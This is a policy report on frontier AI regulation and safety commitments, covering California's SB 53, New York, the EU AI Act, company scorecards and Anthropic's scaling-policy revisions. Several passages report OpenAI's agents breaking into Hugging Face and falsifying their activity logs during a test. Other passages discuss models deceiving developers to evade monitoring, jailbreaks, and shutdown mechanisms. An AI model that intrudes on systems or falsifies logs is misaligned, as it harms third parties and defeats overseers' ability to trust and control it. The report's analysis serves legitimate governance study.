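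Casper and colleagues then separate two kinds of rule. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, such as by banning the release of a certain model. Process regulation limits how they go about it, for example by making them document tests or report incidents. Weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, because a mistaken ban can do a lot of harm, but it is a reason to adopt a process rule sooner, because the rule produces the missing evidence and usually requires little more than paperwork. Without such rules, companies may avoid writing dangers down, since lawyers warn them that such documents can lose them a lawsuit.

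One paper lists 15 process rules that governments could adopt immediately. Its February 2025 survey found that the European Union had fully adopted nine of them and the United States one. SB 53 covers at least five in some form: risk assessments, plans to reduce risk, security measures, whistleblower protection and incident reports. SB 1047 combined process rules, such as audits, with a ban on risky releases. By the paper's reasoning, Newsom had reasonable grounds to hesitate over the ban but weak grounds for rejecting the audits.

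The usual reply is that early rules can lock in the wrong duties. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, accepts that risk and expects California's first choices to shape its approach for years. Several contributors, including Cuéllar, also worked on the 2025 report, so this is not an outside assessment. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* defends SB 53 on similar grounds, because disclosure leaves more room to experiment than rigid technical requirements.

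Casper and colleagues answer objections about cost and about a slide into heavier regulation. They say process rules would lead to substantive ones only if the evidence persuaded legislators. But they underrate the risk that a reporting rule will define "incident" badly, which can keep the most useful evidence from reaching the government. California discovered this within seven months after SB 53 took effect.

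The two sides agree more than their rhetoric suggests. Casper and colleagues criticise a 2024 article in which 17 researchers called for strong evidence before any "highly committal" policy. Five of those researchers, including Li and Rishi Bommasani, later helped produce the California report, which recommends evidence-generating rules of the kind Casper and colleagues want. The remaining dispute is mostly over how much evidence a ban or a duty of care requires.

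### Whether SB 53 changed what developers do

SB 53 had been in force since January 2026 when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face that July. At a hearing on 10 August, an official from the Office of Emergency Services said that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Mission Local reports that the public learned the details from OpenAI and from investigators the company had allowed in on restrictive terms.

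One of the 2025 amendments helps to explain this. Legislators had narrowed some categories of critical safety incident to those that result in harm. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody was hurt at Hugging Face. The law also counts cases where a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to elicit such behaviour. OpenAI's agents had falsified parts of their activity logs during a cybersecurity test. Whether that test was "designed to elicit" deception is debatable, so the state could perhaps have read the clause more strictly.

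Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the attack, but he is defending his own bill, and nobody can now test the claim. Mandatory audits might have exposed the weaknesses earlier, but a yearly check of OpenAI's paperwork could also have missed them.

There is better evidence that SB 53 wrote existing practice into law. Senator Scott Wiener's office said that the bill "codifies" voluntary commitments that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already made. A developer can meet the law's transparency report requirement with the system card it would have issued anyway. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes this more favourably, as an attempt to make voluntary promises enforceable by the state.

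Enforcement depends on what a company has promised. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 published frameworks against 65 criteria from established risk management. The median score was 18%, and phrases such as "may consider" made it hard to tell whether a company had kept its word. They note that what would violate SB 53 "remains legally unclear". Since the state can fine a company for breaking its own plan, a cautious lawyer would advise it to promise less, so the law could make the plans worse.

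Some duties go beyond existing practice, at least on paper, such as the quarterly summaries on internal use and the obligation to explain any weakening of a plan. Outsiders cannot yet tell whether companies comply. Bauer-Kahan said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying". The state's first public summaries of incident and whistleblower reports are not due until January 2027. Attorney General Rob Bonta has opened an investigation into the OpenAI attack.

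As of December 2026, SB 53 has probably changed what large developers must tell the state, but there is little sign that it has changed how they train or release models. Confidence in the second conclusion can only be moderate while the internal-use summaries stay confidential.

### New York, Illinois and California's later laws

New York's legislature passed its own bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul had still not signed it in October, after Newsom had signed SB 53. MultiState (2025), a firm that tracks state legislation, suggested that two matching laws would better withstand federal preemption. Hochul signed the bill in December, after negotiating changes that brought it close to California's law. The legislature's version would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeat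 violations. The final version dropped the ban and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. It kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, compared with 15 days in California. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the final version. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, so compliance cannot be judged yet.

Illinois went further with SB 315, which requires annual independent audits from 2028. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups it with the California and New York laws because all three rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. California legislators had removed an audit requirement from SB 53 the year before. The idea may not have come from California, though, since Bommasani and colleagues had already noted in 2025 that bills in Illinois and New York would require annual audits.

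California returned to audits on 9 September 2026, when Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405, which regulate AI auditors but do not require developers to hire one. From 2029, anyone who sells an AI audit for compliance with state law must register and keep records for ten years, and may not check their own earlier work. SB 813 also creates a voluntary higher tier of state-approved verifiers. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, an audit can help a developer limit its legal liability, which gives companies a reason to want one.

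Nine days later Newsom ordered officials to bring some of the deadlines forward by about a year. His order also raises the possibility of placing verifiers inside frontier companies and developing a "kill switch" that the government could verify. The bill he vetoed in 2024 included both outside auditors and a shutdown mechanism.

The Hugging Face attack is the most likely reason for his change of pace, since the order came two months after it and nothing comparable had followed the expert report. But legislators and advocates had already kept the proposals in circulation for two years, much as Weiss's account of slow influence would predict. OpenAI's leaders, who had opposed SB 1047, were by then asking California to strengthen SB 53.

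### The European Union's duties for general-purpose AI

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, before ChatGPT, and its draft barely touched general-purpose models. The Parliament and the member governments later added duties for these models. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy argued for self-regulation instead, partly to protect European developers. Competition influenced the bargaining, but the compromise a month later still kept binding duties for all general-purpose models and stricter ones for those that pose "systemic risk", which the law presumes when a model is trained with more than 10^25 operations.

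The Act left the details to a Code of Practice. Independent experts drafted it in consultation with nearly 1,000 participants, including developers, academics and campaigners, and published three drafts before the final text of July 2025. The first draft listed six types of systemic risk. The final text lists four that every signatory must assess: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Large-scale discrimination and automated AI research are no longer separate entries. The drafts show that the text changed during the consultation, but not whose comments changed it.

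Signing the code is voluntary, but it gives developers a recognised way to show that they comply with the Act. As Stelling and colleagues explain, signatories must give the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets specified criteria, whereas California lets a company set its own criteria. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed all of it. xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign, although the Act's duties still apply to it.

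Those duties began in August 2025. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, the maximum fine is €600 million, a much stronger reason to comply than California's penalty. Four months is too short to expect a completed case, so a lack of fines by December would be little evidence of whether developers are complying.

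### Why Europe postponed its high-risk rules

The AI Act has a separate set of duties for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants or forms part of a medical device. Most of these duties were due to take effect in August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a later law, postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. It took effect on 27 July, six days before the original deadline, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

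The Commission's official reason was that the rules were not yet workable. The European standards bodies had not finished the technical standards companies were supposed to follow, so companies could hardly prepare for inspections. Several governments had also not yet chosen the authorities that would enforce the rules.

The evidence for competitive pressure is also substantial. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, warned that the rules threatened Europe's competitiveness and asked for a two-year pause. That month a Commission spokesman ruled out any pause, but in November the Commission proposed one as part of a programme to reduce burdens on business.

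These explanations predict different outcomes. If the missing standards were the whole cause, the Commission would have delayed only the rules that depended on them. That is roughly what happened, since the duties for general-purpose models, which had a finished code, kept their dates. The Omnibus also added a ban on AI systems that generate intimate images without consent, which is odd for a law meant only to reduce the burden on industry.

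The standards were already late when the spokesman ruled out a pause, so their lateness alone cannot explain the reversal. The Commission could have issued temporary guidance or delayed only enforcement. The EU probably chose which rules to postpone according to how workable they were. Pressure from business may have made a long postponement more acceptable than the alternatives, but confidence in this is low because the evidence for it is timing. Minutes showing that the Commission weighed temporary guidance against delay would be stronger evidence than another comparison of dates.

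## Whether developers keep the promises they make to governments

California's SB 53 turned some of the developers' voluntary promises into legal duties. How much the law adds depends on whether the companies were already keeping those promises. Several groups of researchers have tried to find out by scoring companies' compliance with each promise.

People who say that a promise "worked" may mean that the company kept it, that the company acted because of the promise, or that the action made a disaster less likely. These claims need different evidence, because a company can keep a promise to do something it was already doing, or something that makes nobody safer.

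### How to score a promise

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored the promises that AI companies made to the Biden administration. Seven companies signed in July 2023, eight more that September, and Apple in July 2024. All 16 made essentially the same eight commitments, which ranged from testing models and protecting them from theft to labelling AI-generated images and training workers. The scoring had five steps:

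1. Split each commitment into smaller claims, using its own wording. This turned eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators.
2. Write down what evidence would earn a "yes".
3. Search the company's own public documents for that evidence. Wang and colleagues accepted documents up to 31 December 2024 and excluded leaks and news reports.
4. Have two people score every company on every indicator separately, then settle disagreements by discussion. The two scorers agreed at first on 363 of the 480 scores.
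5. Average the results.

One indicator concerns employees who might steal or leak a model. The signatories had promised "a robust insider threat detection program" in line with how they protect their most valuable trade secrets. A company earned the point if its documents showed that it ran such a programme for its AI models or services.

Anthropic earned the point on insider threats because its safety framework mentions an insider risk programme. Salesforce sells insider threat detection to other firms, but it scored zero because the scorers found no evidence that it protected its own AI that way. OpenAI also scored zero, although Wang and colleagues cite a 2024 news article beside its score headlined "OpenAI is Hiring Someone to Investigate its Own Employees". The headline suggests that OpenAI had a programme or was building one, but the rules did not award points based on news articles.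 Palantir got the point without evidence because the scorers did not think it was developing frontier models and treated the promise as kept by default.

### What the White House scores show

The average company scored 53%. OpenAI came first with 83% (25 of the 30 points) and Apple last with 13% (4 points).

Companies did worst at protecting model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief could use to run a copy. Wang and colleagues give an average of 17% for this commitment in their abstract, with 11 of the 16 companies at zero, but their tables show 23%, with ten at zero. The figures differ because the abstract counts Palantir as 0% and the tables count it as 100% by default. Without Palantir, the average is 18%, so the abstract's figure is the better summary.

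A company may have scored zero on a commitment it kept, because it published nothing about what it did. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. A company could have guarded its model weights closely but kept its methods private, perhaps because describing them would help a thief. Silence is much closer to a breach of the public reporting commitment, on which companies averaged 64%. Even that figure needs caution, because the July 2023 promises covered only models more powerful than any then released, and some of the flagship models that Wang and colleagues scored may not have met that condition.

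Some of the points are also generous. Companies whose models produced no sound or images received all four points for watermarking, which marks AI-generated content so people can identify it. Without those points, Anthropic's score would fall from 80% to 77%. Half of Palantir's 14 points came by default, and without them its score would fall from 47% to 30%. Meta earned a point for protecting children by working with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Wang and colleagues credited useful steps even when a company's other conduct worked against the same goal, because the promise to "protect children" did not specify what would count.

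MIT Technology Review got similar results in 2024 by asking the seven original signatories what they had done. Six replied. According to Wang and colleagues, the magazine found progress on testing, watermarking and safety research, but less on sharing information and rewarding outsiders who report flaws. The scores therefore show only that, 17 months after the first promises, the public could not confirm nearly half of what the companies had agreed to do.

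### What companies promised in Seoul

The promises made at the Seoul summit went further. The British and South Korean governments announced them on 21 May 2024 (AGORA, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024). Sixteen companies signed at first and four joined later. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) quotes the main terms. Signatories agreed to assess a model's risks before deploying it and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They also agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable, and to explain what they would do if a model reached one. They promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

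The easiest promise to check is that each company would publish a safety framework before the Paris summit of February 2025. METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, still showed seven signatories without one in March 2025. Two others were borderline, because IBM had only summarised its existing practices and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on its devices. The other 11 companies had clearly published frameworks.

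Nvidia published a framework later in 2025, bringing the total to 12 of 20 signatories by December. None of the three Chinese signatories (Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI) had published one. Neither had Mistral, Inflection or the Technology Innovation Institute, according to METR's December list.

Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) still had no framework by June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The index does not cover the other four, so 12 of 20 remains the latest full count.

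In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, also made a domestic pledge to test their models before release. Zhang and colleagues cite a survey in which only three of 13 Chinese developers had published results of risk evaluations. They also mention reports that DeepSeek had tested its models for self-replication and cyberattack skills without releasing the findings, which again shows that a company may have tested its models even if it published no results.

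The promise not to develop or deploy a dangerous model is much harder to test. It applies only when a company concludes that a model has reached a threshold and that no available safeguard is good enough. The company sets the threshold and makes both judgements. An absence of observed breaches is therefore weak evidence, at best, that signatories are keeping their word, because they may never have decided that the condition was met.

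In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its own pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. That decision is hard to reconcile with the Seoul promise it made to two governments, which a company cannot change by revising its own policy.

### How much the frameworks promise

A company can make a promise easier to keep by weakening it, so it also matters how much the frameworks commit companies to. Stelling and colleagues, at the non-profit SaferAI, scored 12 frameworks against criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The scores measure what the written policies contain, not whether companies followed them. The median was 18%, so a typical policy contained little of what risk managers in those industries would expect.

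Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field, so they also calculated what a company would score if it adopted the best practice found at any of the 12 on each criterion. Suppose company A scores 80% on audits and 0% on incident response, while company B scores 0% and 60%. With equal weights, they average 40% and 30%, but a company that copied the better practice in each area would score 70%. For the real frameworks, this combined score was 54%, three times the median.

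The gap was widest in risk governance (who makes decisions and who checks them), where the combined best practices scored 75% and the median company scored 20%. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having an executive in charge of risk was also zero. Banks and airlines have long had both, so the newness of AI science is a poor excuse for not having them. But the 54% shows only that each practice is feasible for some company, not that one company could adopt them all and still keep up with its rivals.

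#### Promises that are hard to break

Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" even for a pause in development. A company that promises only to consider pausing can keep training without breaking its promise, so counting only broken promises would favour the vaguest companies.

*Big tech voluntary pledges on AI reporting bring confusion, summit hears* (Hersey, 2025) reports that at the Paris summit, Lisa Soder of the think tank Interface criticised the frequent use of "we may decide". Sara Hooker, then Cohere's head of research, said at the same event that her company's response centred on privacy, security and the effects of AI in different languages, while other companies were more focused on "maybe more sci fi, long-term risks". Cohere's 8% may therefore partly reflect a disagreement about which risks matter, although the company had signed a commitment about severe risks.

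#### Promises that change

Stelling and colleagues also found that some revisions weakened commitments or made them less specific without a clear justification. A company may have good reasons to relax a rule, such as discovering that a test measures the wrong thing. But unless it publishes a log of changes with its reasons, outsiders cannot easily tell whether it learned something or gave in to pressure.

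Frequent revision makes it harder to tell whether a company has kept its promises. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy since September 2023, five of them from February 2026 or later. Anyone who scores a company only against its current policy will miss promises the company deleted before it could break them. SB 53's requirement to explain important changes should help.

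### The 2026 scorecard

The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter, published the latest edition of its index in July 2026, with evidence up to 3 June. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. Each expert graded only the areas they knew well and decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged the grades. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, Meta a D+, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D-. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

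*AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) announced the previous edition, which graded eight of the nine companies in December. The grades of OpenAI, xAI, DeepSeek and Z.ai then fell, and only Meta's rose. Part of the change may come from the method, because the institute added indicators on serious incidents and military use, a new expert joined the panel, and, for the first time, xAI did not return the survey.

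These grades reflect how experts rate a company's safety more than whether it keeps its promises. DeepSeek received a failing grade although it never signed the Seoul commitments. One indicator is whether a company endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence, though no company had promised to do so.

The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if a model became too dangerous. Some had added an escape clause that makes their restraint depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded from the Institute's index that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a durable replacement. The competition explanation predicts these weaker pledges, and they are better evidence than any of the index's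 grades because anyone can compare the old wording with the new.

### Whether the promises made a difference

The table shows which of the three claims each scoring can support.

| Scoring | The company kept its promise | It did so because it had promised | This reduced risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, on the White House commitments | Partly, as far as public documents show | No | No |
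| METR's list of frameworks | Yes, but only for publishing a framework | Partly, from the timing | No |
| Stelling and colleagues, on the content of frameworks | No, because they measured how much companies promised | No | No |
| Future of Life Institute's index | Partly, where it records weakened pledges | No | Only as expert opinion |

#### Did companies act because they had promised?

Wang and colleagues searched for anything companies had done since the start of 2023, although the first companies did not sign until July. A company could therefore earn points for something it had done months before it promised to. Salesforce earned its point for protecting children by taking part in a task force, based on a source from 2019, four years before the company signed. All 16 companies earned the point for describing what their models can do, which they would have done anyway to sell the models.

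Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and those that signed in September averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. They also found that members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the rest. Membership itself could earn a company two of the 30 points, which is about 7 of the 33 percentage points between the groups. The rest of the gap may exist because companies with large safety teams are more likely to join. Separating these explanations would require comparing signatories with similar companies that never signed.

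The dates of the Seoul frameworks are better evidence that a promise changed what companies did. The promise cannot have caused the earliest frameworks, since METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* dates the first to September 2023, eight months before the summit. But Hersey reported from Paris in February 2025 that signatories had started to publish theirs just as the deadline arrived. Eleven had published by March, and only one more did in the next nine months. The European Union was also drafting rules about frameworks, but those rules did not take effect until August 2025, so they explain the timing less well. The Seoul commitments probably led some companies to publish a framework sooner than they otherwise would have (moderate confidence). There is no similar evidence that the commitments stopped anyone from training or releasing a model.

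#### Did keeping the promises reduce risk?

An average of 30 equally weighted indicators is a poor measure of danger. Under the White House scoring, a company gains as much from supporting AI training for students as from restricting access to its model weights, though the theft of a frontier model could do far more harm than a lack of student training.

OpenAI had the highest score in that study, and two of the experts behind the 2026 index singled it out for testing the broadest range of risks. The index appeared in the same month that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. That incident is a reason not to treat a high score as a forecast of safe conduct, though it does not prove that the company's precautions were useless, because there might have been more or worse incidents without them. To support such a forecast, researchers would have to show that companies with higher scores later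 had fewer serious incidents relative to the amount of risky work they did.

### The case for voluntary promises

Supporters of voluntary promises point out that governments can obtain them quickly. The White House had its first seven signatures in July 2023, at least two years before the European Union's or California's duties for frontier developers began. This speed is an advantage, but developers can still be slow to do what they promised. Four in ten of the Seoul signatories had no clear framework ten months after their deadline.

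Promises also let companies try different methods before a legislature writes one into law. Wang and colleagues add that companies can pursue goals other than reducing their legal risk, and can use the same approach in several countries. The frameworks differ, and the 54% score for combined best practices suggests that different companies have found different useful practices. But others learn little from an experiment if nobody publishes the results, and most of the White House commitments required no publication. Anthropic's web page matching each of its promises to what it has done is an exception that others could easily copy. The slow spread of good practices also suggests that companies are not learning much from one another, or are unwilling to commit the resources to apply what they learn.

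Competition also limits what promises can achieve. Wang and colleagues note that voluntary measures are less likely to succeed when they require coordinated action.

The best argument for these promises is that they can serve as a draft for later law. Zhang and colleagues trace this argument to Holden Karnofsky, who made it about companies' "if-then" commitments. His prediction has held up well, since the European Union, California and New York all built frameworks for such commitments into their rules.

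Critics worry that a promise can also delay a law by making the problem look already dealt with. The White House commitments were meant to last until regulation replaced them, and more than three years later no federal law had done so. But disputes over preemption and the House leadership's lack of urgency explain much of that delay, and there is no known record of a legislator dropping a bill because companies had already promised enough.

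A clearer cost is that a law built on companies' own promises can inherit their vague wording, which makes it hard to enforce.

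## Whether companies' own safety policies govern what they train and release

The Seoul commitments led most signatories to publish a safety framework. It is harder to tell whether a framework restrains the company that wrote it, because the company interprets its own rules and can rewrite them.

Most frameworks rely on if-then rules. If a model reaches a specified capability and the required safeguards are missing, the company must stop training the model or hold back its release. For example, the capability might be guiding someone with a basic science degree through making a biological weapon. The safeguards might be a filter that blocks such conversations and enough security to stop criminals from stealing the model.

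A company gives up little when it adopts such a rule, and it immediately gains credibility with regulators and job applicants. The rule starts to constrain the company later, when a model approaches X. By then the company already has most of the benefits, so it weighs the burden of obeying the rule against the consequences of rewriting it, such as bad press and angry staff. Such a rule can therefore change conduct when the safeguard takes months of engineering, but fail when it would require pausing for several years. Anthropic's policy has faced both situations.

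### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic published the first framework of this type, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Eleven companies later adopted similar frameworks, according to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research group GovAI. Anthropic grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter levels for more dangerous models. The table draws on the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) and, for the escape clause, on Williams and Freund.

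| Version | Date | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | First version, with a narrow escape clause |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | More flexible testing and a wider escape clause |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | Two separate thresholds for automating AI research |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | A narrower security standard for ASL-3 |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | No commitment to pause; new reports and public goals |
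| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | A clearer research threshold, and a note that Anthropic may still choose to pause |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | More power over external reviews for the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | A new threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | A revised research threshold and new rules on redaction |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless the company's safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Readers reasonably took this to mean that Anthropic would pause if the safeguards were not ready.

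But the commitment always had an escape clause. In the first version, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help to prevent it. In the second version, ordinary competition could trigger the clause. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer "will pass, or be on track to imminently pass" one of its thresholds without equivalent protections, and it would then also press the US government to act.

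Anthropic had relaxed smaller rules too. On its policy updates page, Anthropic (2026) lists four lapses from the first year. In two of them, it finished a round of tests three days late and did not design the tests in one area to establish the safety margin that the policy required. Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal risk, and it deserves credit for disclosing them. But it dealt with these two partly by loosening the rules. The next version of the policy doubled the interval between tests to six months and replaced the fixed margin with rough estimates.

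In May 2025, Anthropic removed sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers that ASL-3 security had to resist. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3. Anthropic said the danger at this level came mainly from large numbers of users getting help with weapons, which is more likely to happen through a jailbreak (a way of tricking a model past its safeguards) than through theft of the model. This argument is sensible, but the timing suggests that Anthropic also made the change because the old standard was hard to meet.

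### What version 3.0 dropped, kept and added

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) removed the language that implied a pause. It also moved the most demanding safeguards, such as protecting model weights from state-backed thieves, into a list of recommendations for the whole industry. The company wrote that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

Anthropic attributed the change to "a collective action problem". It said that if one company paused while others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Here a developer gives the competition explanation for its own policy change. Anthropic added that the situation had not yet arisen, so it gave up the rule in anticipation of such competition.

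Some of Anthropic's commitments remained unconditional. It promised to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 against chemical and biological weapons, to maintain channels for staff to report violations, and to commission a yearly outside check of whether it had followed its procedures. These commitments are binding only to a limited extent, because the board can change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

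The new version added Risk Reports, which Anthropic must publish every three to six months. They assess the overall danger from its models, including some it uses only internally, and explain why it went ahead with them. The new version also added a Frontier Safety Roadmap of public goals that are explicitly not "hard commitments". According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company finished an automated system for finding jailbreaks in October 2026, almost three months before the target date. But it chose a goal it already thought achievable, and it graded the result itself.

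#### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic also promised to delay its own work in two situations involving "highly capable" models, roughly those that could dramatically speed up AI research:

- If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong case for safety or no longer has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make a strong case for safety, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

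Neither promise applies when a close rival has weak safeguards. The race model predicts the most pressure to cut corners on safety in that situation, which Anthropic also used to justify the rewrite. In version 3.4, Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too, which leaves the decision entirely to its judgement.

Third, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match a rival's better safeguard if it could do so at similar or lower cost, though it will not necessarily delay anything to do this. Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic used to start with strong safeguards that it could lower if rivals were lax, and that it now starts with weaker ones that it will raise if rivals raise theirs or if it has a clear lead.

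#### A separate policy for the law

Anthropic has a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, for meeting legal duties such as those in California's SB 53. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi relays a complaint by Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, that this second framework is weaker and has no binding provisions on internal use of models. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objects that the company has written one policy for the law and another "for real".

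One innocent reason for having two documents is that the legal definitions of catastrophic risk differ from Anthropic's. But having two also lets Anthropic keep its more ambitious promises out of the plan that California can enforce.

### The dispute over the pause

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023. He says a voluntary pause was never a core goal. He wanted targets that would push companies to work harder on safeguards, and practices that legislators could later require of everyone. He regrets that the original policy gave such a strong impression of a unilateral commitment, and thinks such a commitment was never a good idea. In his view, a company that paused alone in 2026 would look alarmist, and its rivals would probably find it easier to raise money and recruit.

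Critics reply that Anthropic's own staff had described the policy as binding. One critic recalls more than a dozen conversations in which employees said so. Some of these took place because the critic suspected Anthropic of breaking an earlier promise not to advance the frontier. Others say people made career decisions based on the policy. Karnofsky answers that he has seen few specifics about who promised what to whom.

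Recollections of private conversations are weak evidence by themselves, but the wording of version 2.2 and Karnofsky's regrets support them. Williams and Freund also conclude that Anthropic gave the impression of a binding pause and failed to correct it. The evidence does not show that anyone meant to deceive, and the escape clause was public, although it was in a footnote.

Williams and Freund have mixed views on whether the change was wise. They first reacted negatively, but came to think it was better for Anthropic to drop a promise openly than to keep one it would not honour. They also value the new reports. They worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the added transparency, and they wish Anthropic had promised minimum staffing for its safety goals.

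Two of their claims are in tension. They think that dropping the promise to pause makes Anthropic more likely to release a dangerously risky model, but they had already thought the company was unlikely to pause. If it would never have paused, dropping the promise changes little about what it releases. The main loss would be the public embarrassment of breaking the promise, which might have forced an argument inside the company or prompted a government to intervene.

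Williams and Freund also argue that a company that blames a collective action problem should campaign harder for regulation. Anthropic's chief executive has since moved in that direction. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes legislation that would include mandatory testing and limits on the speed of AI development. He still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", but writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He names no capability or test that would trigger this, so outsiders could not tell when Anthropic should stop under its promise.

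### Whether the old policy changed Anthropic's conduct

The best evidence that safety policies influence what companies do is the ASL-3 protections that Anthropic activated in May 2025. They included classifiers, which are separate AI systems that monitor conversations and block help with chemical and biological weapons.

Karnofsky says that researchers prioritised these classifiers largely because the policy required resistance to jailbreaks. Once the classifiers were built, engineers had to run them cheaply inside Anthropic's products and keep them up to date. Other staff dealt with customers whose harmless questions had been blocked, decided whom to exempt, and made sure partner companies selling access to the models ran the same filters. Many of these people had other priorities. Karnofsky believes that without a written goal and an official responsible for it, some teams would not have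 taken the work seriously, leaving the defences weak.

He works for Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, so he is not a neutral witness. But he also reports results that do not flatter the policy, which he would have had little reason to do if he only wanted to defend it. He calls its effect on information security mixed, partly because staff disagreed about what ASL-3 security required, and he is unsure whether the work on jailbreaks was worth the effort.

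The filters annoyed paying customers, so commercial motives do not explain them well. A stronger alternative explanation is that Anthropic's staff already worried about biological weapons and would have built something similar without a policy. OpenAI introduced comparable safeguards in July 2025, but it also had a written framework by then, so its conduct does not show whether a company would add such safeguards without one.

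The old policy probably made the ASL-3 protections stronger than they would otherwise have been (moderate confidence), but there is no public record of it stopping a training run. This fits the difference in how hard the measures were to carry out. The filters were expensive but feasible, while Karnofsky saw no plausible way to meet the higher security standards in time except by pausing, potentially for years, or restricting models so tightly that the effect would be similar. Anthropic rewrote the policy before those standards applied.

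### Whether the policy discouraged honest warnings

Anthropic's defenders also criticize the old policy for giving the company an incentive to find that no model had crossed a high threshold, since declaring that one had would have brought very burdensome duties. If they are right, Anthropic should have been most reluctant to declare a threshold crossed when it could not put the required safeguards in place, and readier to do so once the duties became lighter.

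Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's safety policy, as Williams and Freund explain, a model crossed the lower of two research thresholds if it could do the whole job of a junior researcher working remotely for the company. Anthropic then had to publish a case explaining how it had reduced the risk of a model pursuing its own goals. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and depended on more subjective judgements than it would like. It published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway. Two weeks later Anthropic removed the threshold in version 3.0.

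That sequence suggests an incentive problem, though honest uncertainty would have produced much the same sequence. Anthropic activated ASL-3 protections when it could not rule out that Opus 4 needed them, which is evidence against a general reluctance to apply safeguards. The incentive problem applied, at most, to duties that the company thought it could not meet.

#### The research threshold after version 3.0

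The remaining threshold concerns AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. Anthropic treats it as met if AI could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if progress doubles and automated research is plausibly a major reason.

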